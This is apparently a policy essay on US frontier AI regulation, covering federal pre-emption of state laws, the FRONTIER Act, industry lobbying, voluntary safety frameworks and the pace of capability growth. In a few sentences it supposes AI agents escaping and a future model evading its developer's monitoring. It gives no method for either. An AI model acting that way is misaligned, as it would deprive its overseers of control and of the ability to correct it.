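The July bill's restriction covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but they are the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. A developer could argue in court that the clause displaced laws that states have already passed, even though the word "new" might seem to protect them. That argument could rest on the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which says that the clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois.

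Trahan's November outline would turn the restriction into a federal minimum that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that nobody had published the full text. A federal minimum could still lead to lawsuits. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal government but less demanding audits, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall or compare the rules one by one.

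### One rulebook or fifty

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a single national standard. At a December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he warned that states might define AI products differently. He gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the personal information needed to do so. Companies could find it impossible to comply with every law, and small ones might withdraw from some states.

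CCIA's chief economist has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it has little bearing on safety laws that are worded mostly alike and apply to perhaps half a dozen rich companies.

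There is a better argument for federal law on catastrophic risk in particular. A pathogen or an escaped AI agent would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match. Fiefia, who defends state regulation, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

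He objects that Congress has not done its part. States can try different rules and give Congress examples, and he pointed out that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The past two years support him. As Hendrix notes, the June draft appears to draw on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Without those laws, Congress would have had less reason to act. Competition between states has also improved the law, because Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped.

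Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can abolish state laws in a day, but the tests and licensed auditors that are supposed to replace them could take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days just to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

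Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only once the matching federal one is working. If federal audits started in 2029, for example, Illinois would keep its own audit requirement until then. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules for a while, but that is a modest burden and worth accepting to avoid a period with no rules.

### The president's objections

President Trump sees AI as critical to competition with other countries and as a driver of the American stock market, according to AP. In his executive order, he argued that fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, that some states would make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that states were regulating business beyond their borders. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House priorities listed by AP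 include child protection, electricity prices and intellectual property, but not catastrophic risk.

A person can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose regulating it, because delaying AI also causes deaths. Suppose AI would soon produce a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, and a safety law holds it back by six months. The delay causes 50,000 deaths. The law is still worth passing if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than one in 20,000. Supporters of regulation think a decent law would easily do this. Opponents reply that nobody has shown that any existing proposal would, whereas the delay is certain.

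That reply is reasonable, but the two sides of the comparison are not equally well founded. Frontier safety laws do not regulate medicines, and most of their duties would not delay a model by close to six months. Publishing a framework or reporting an escape takes a few people's time. The argument is stronger against a licence or a long halt, which could delay everything the model might do.

Trump's objections matter because he can veto a bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them voted to override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach two-thirds. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which can keep a bill from a vote. None of the speakers at the December debate was confident that comprehensive AI legislation would become law within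 a year.

### What the companies want

AI companies have become much more supportive of regulation, at least in public. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Liccardo says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits.

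Many people inside the companies seem sincerely worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI research. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement.

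The statement calls for the ability to slow down but not for a law requiring anyone to do so, so a company can support it without giving anything up. Similarly, a company risks little by calling for national rules while Congress seems unable to pass any. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. The following month, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. A company's position on a bill that might pass is therefore better evidence of whether it would accept regulation than its general support for the idea.

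A company that supports regulation may have mixed motives. Innes and Sam mention research suggesting that firms sometimes reduce pollution voluntarily to encourage stricter standards, because the standards raise their rivals' costs. If Anthropic already pays for outside evaluation, a law that requires it costs Anthropic little and its competitors a lot. Even a firm indifferent to catastrophic risk could support a good law for this reason. Legislators should check whether such a rule reduces risk, but they should not reject it just because it suits a large company.

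The FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds are poor evidence of regulatory capture, because they do not exempt the leading companies. The act would put its second level of duties on developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Its heaviest duties would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

The power to change the thresholds is more worrying. The official summary says that the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise them and mentions no power to lower them. As dangerous models become cheaper to build, officials might therefore be able to exempt more developers from the law but not to cover more. Companies just above the thresholds would have a strong incentive to lobby for an increase.

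Investors and executives are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

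This spending can be a sound investment even for a firm with no opinion about safety. If a law would cost a firm $250 million, a $100 million campaign pays for itself on average when it has more than a 40% chance of blocking the law. Legislators in other states who see what happens to Bores might also decide to write bills on other subjects. However, the spending doesn't show that anyone bought a particular vote, and money on one side partly offsets money on the other.

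The clearest sign of industry influence is what was cut from bills. Between introduction and signing, California's and New York's bills lost audit requirements, liability provisions, large fines and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Companies had opposed most of these provisions. Legislators may have had good reasons of their own to drop some of them, but nearly all the changes went in the direction the industry wanted.

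### Do voluntary policies bring laws closer?

Paul Christiano expected responsible scaling policies to help legislators by showing them what was practical, building experience with testing, and getting people used to the idea that a developer might have to stop. He said he would have had serious reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder. One critic replied that the policies would create an appearance of safety and let companies write the rules they would later have to follow.

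Voluntary safety frameworks have both helped and hindered legislation. SB 53 and its successors require frameworks of the kind that companies had already published, and legislators probably could not have devised them so quickly from nothing. But legislators also copied the frameworks' weaknesses, and companies have used voluntary measures to argue against binding ones. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such agreements are voluntary, so the developer could have substituted a voluntary commitment for a legal duty.

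In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe an industry that restrains itself to forestall regulation. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend money organising and lobbying for a law, which the firms lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

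In a simplified example, a law would give the public precautions it values at 60, and campaigning for the law would cost 25. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns, for a net gain of 35. If the firms volunteer precautions worth 36 to the public, a law would add only 24, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The public then does not campaign, and the firms avoid a law that would have required precautions worth 60.

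The public is slightly better off without the law. Maxwell and colleagues reach the same conclusion under certain conditions, once they count what everyone saves on lobbying. They also find that firms do nothing if campaigning is so expensive that they face no threat of a law. If campaigning is very cheap, firms may also do nothing, because they would have to offer almost as much as the law would require.

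The threat of law can change what firms do before any law exists. In the 1998 working version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell and colleagues studied American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although the government did not regulate them. Releases relative to industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers tried to account for income, population and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership, but states with many conservationists may still differ in other ways, such as having cleaner kinds of factory.

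Several AI companies have also responded to legal threats by publishing or expanding their safety frameworks as the Californian and European deadlines approached. But in the model, firms cannot take back their voluntary precautions, as when they have built cleaner factories. A safety framework is much easier to change than a factory. In the example, the firms could promise precautions worth 36, wait for the campaign to collapse, and then cut them to 18. The public could campaign again, but it would have lost a year or more.

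The effect of a voluntary policy on legislation depends largely on whether the company can withdraw it. A policy that a company can abandon at any time may reduce pressure for a law without providing lasting protection. Legislators could address this by making these policies legally binding for a fixed period, or by passing a stricter law that takes effect automatically if companies weaken them.

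Sometimes officials settle for a voluntary agreement because they cannot get anything stronger. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax. The White House Accord differs in that the president who signed it opposed regulation himself. The accord can't have delayed a law that he was about to support, but it may have given members of Congress an excuse to wait.

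### Eighteen months

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. Auditors need some of that time to prepare, but AI developers will keep advancing their systems in the meantime.

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If models could complete tasks of two working days in July 2026, they could complete tasks of about nine working weeks by the time the audits began.

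The trend is very uncertain, and small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6 times |

METR, which developed the measure, found a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and about seven months from 2019 to 2025. It also warned in May 2026 that its tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the latest models are still on the trend. Danger also may not grow in proportion to task length. A model that completes tasks 23 times longer might be no more dangerous than its predecessor, or it might be the first that can evade its developer's monitoring.

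Even at the slowest of these rates, the auditors would face very different systems from those that legislators had in mind. Federal law would probably arrive even later. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2028 and officials took the full 180 days to write the minimum requirements, they would finish two years after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. At one doubling every four months, the tasks that AI systems can complete would have become 64 times longer in those two years.

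A legislature short of time could first enact the powers that need little preparation. Officials could start receiving incident reports, or order a halt in an emergency, within weeks of a law's passage. Audits require trained auditors and agreed tests, so the legislature could add them once someone is able to do them. It could also make stricter rules start when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, rather than on a date chosen years earlier.

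### The lawmakers' appeal to the companies

On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, asked the companies to act without waiting for government. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which the leading developers would negotiate together, with outside organisations verifying compliance. The lawmakers called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot".

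Three people who have had more success than almost anyone else in passing AI safety laws still expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They proposed the pact for that reason, but insisted that it would not replace state, federal or international action. At the time, their own laws were either new, not yet in force, or still waiting for auditors.

A pact could start much sooner than a law, and outside verification would make it stronger than a set of separate pledges. It would also face the problems of any agreement between competitors, including antitrust law and the temptation to cheat. The companies would have more reason to negotiate seriously if they expected a stricter law without one. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, may be able to strengthen that expectation. But an indifferent firm might join the pact only to make such a law seem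 unnecessary, and leave once Congress had lost interest.
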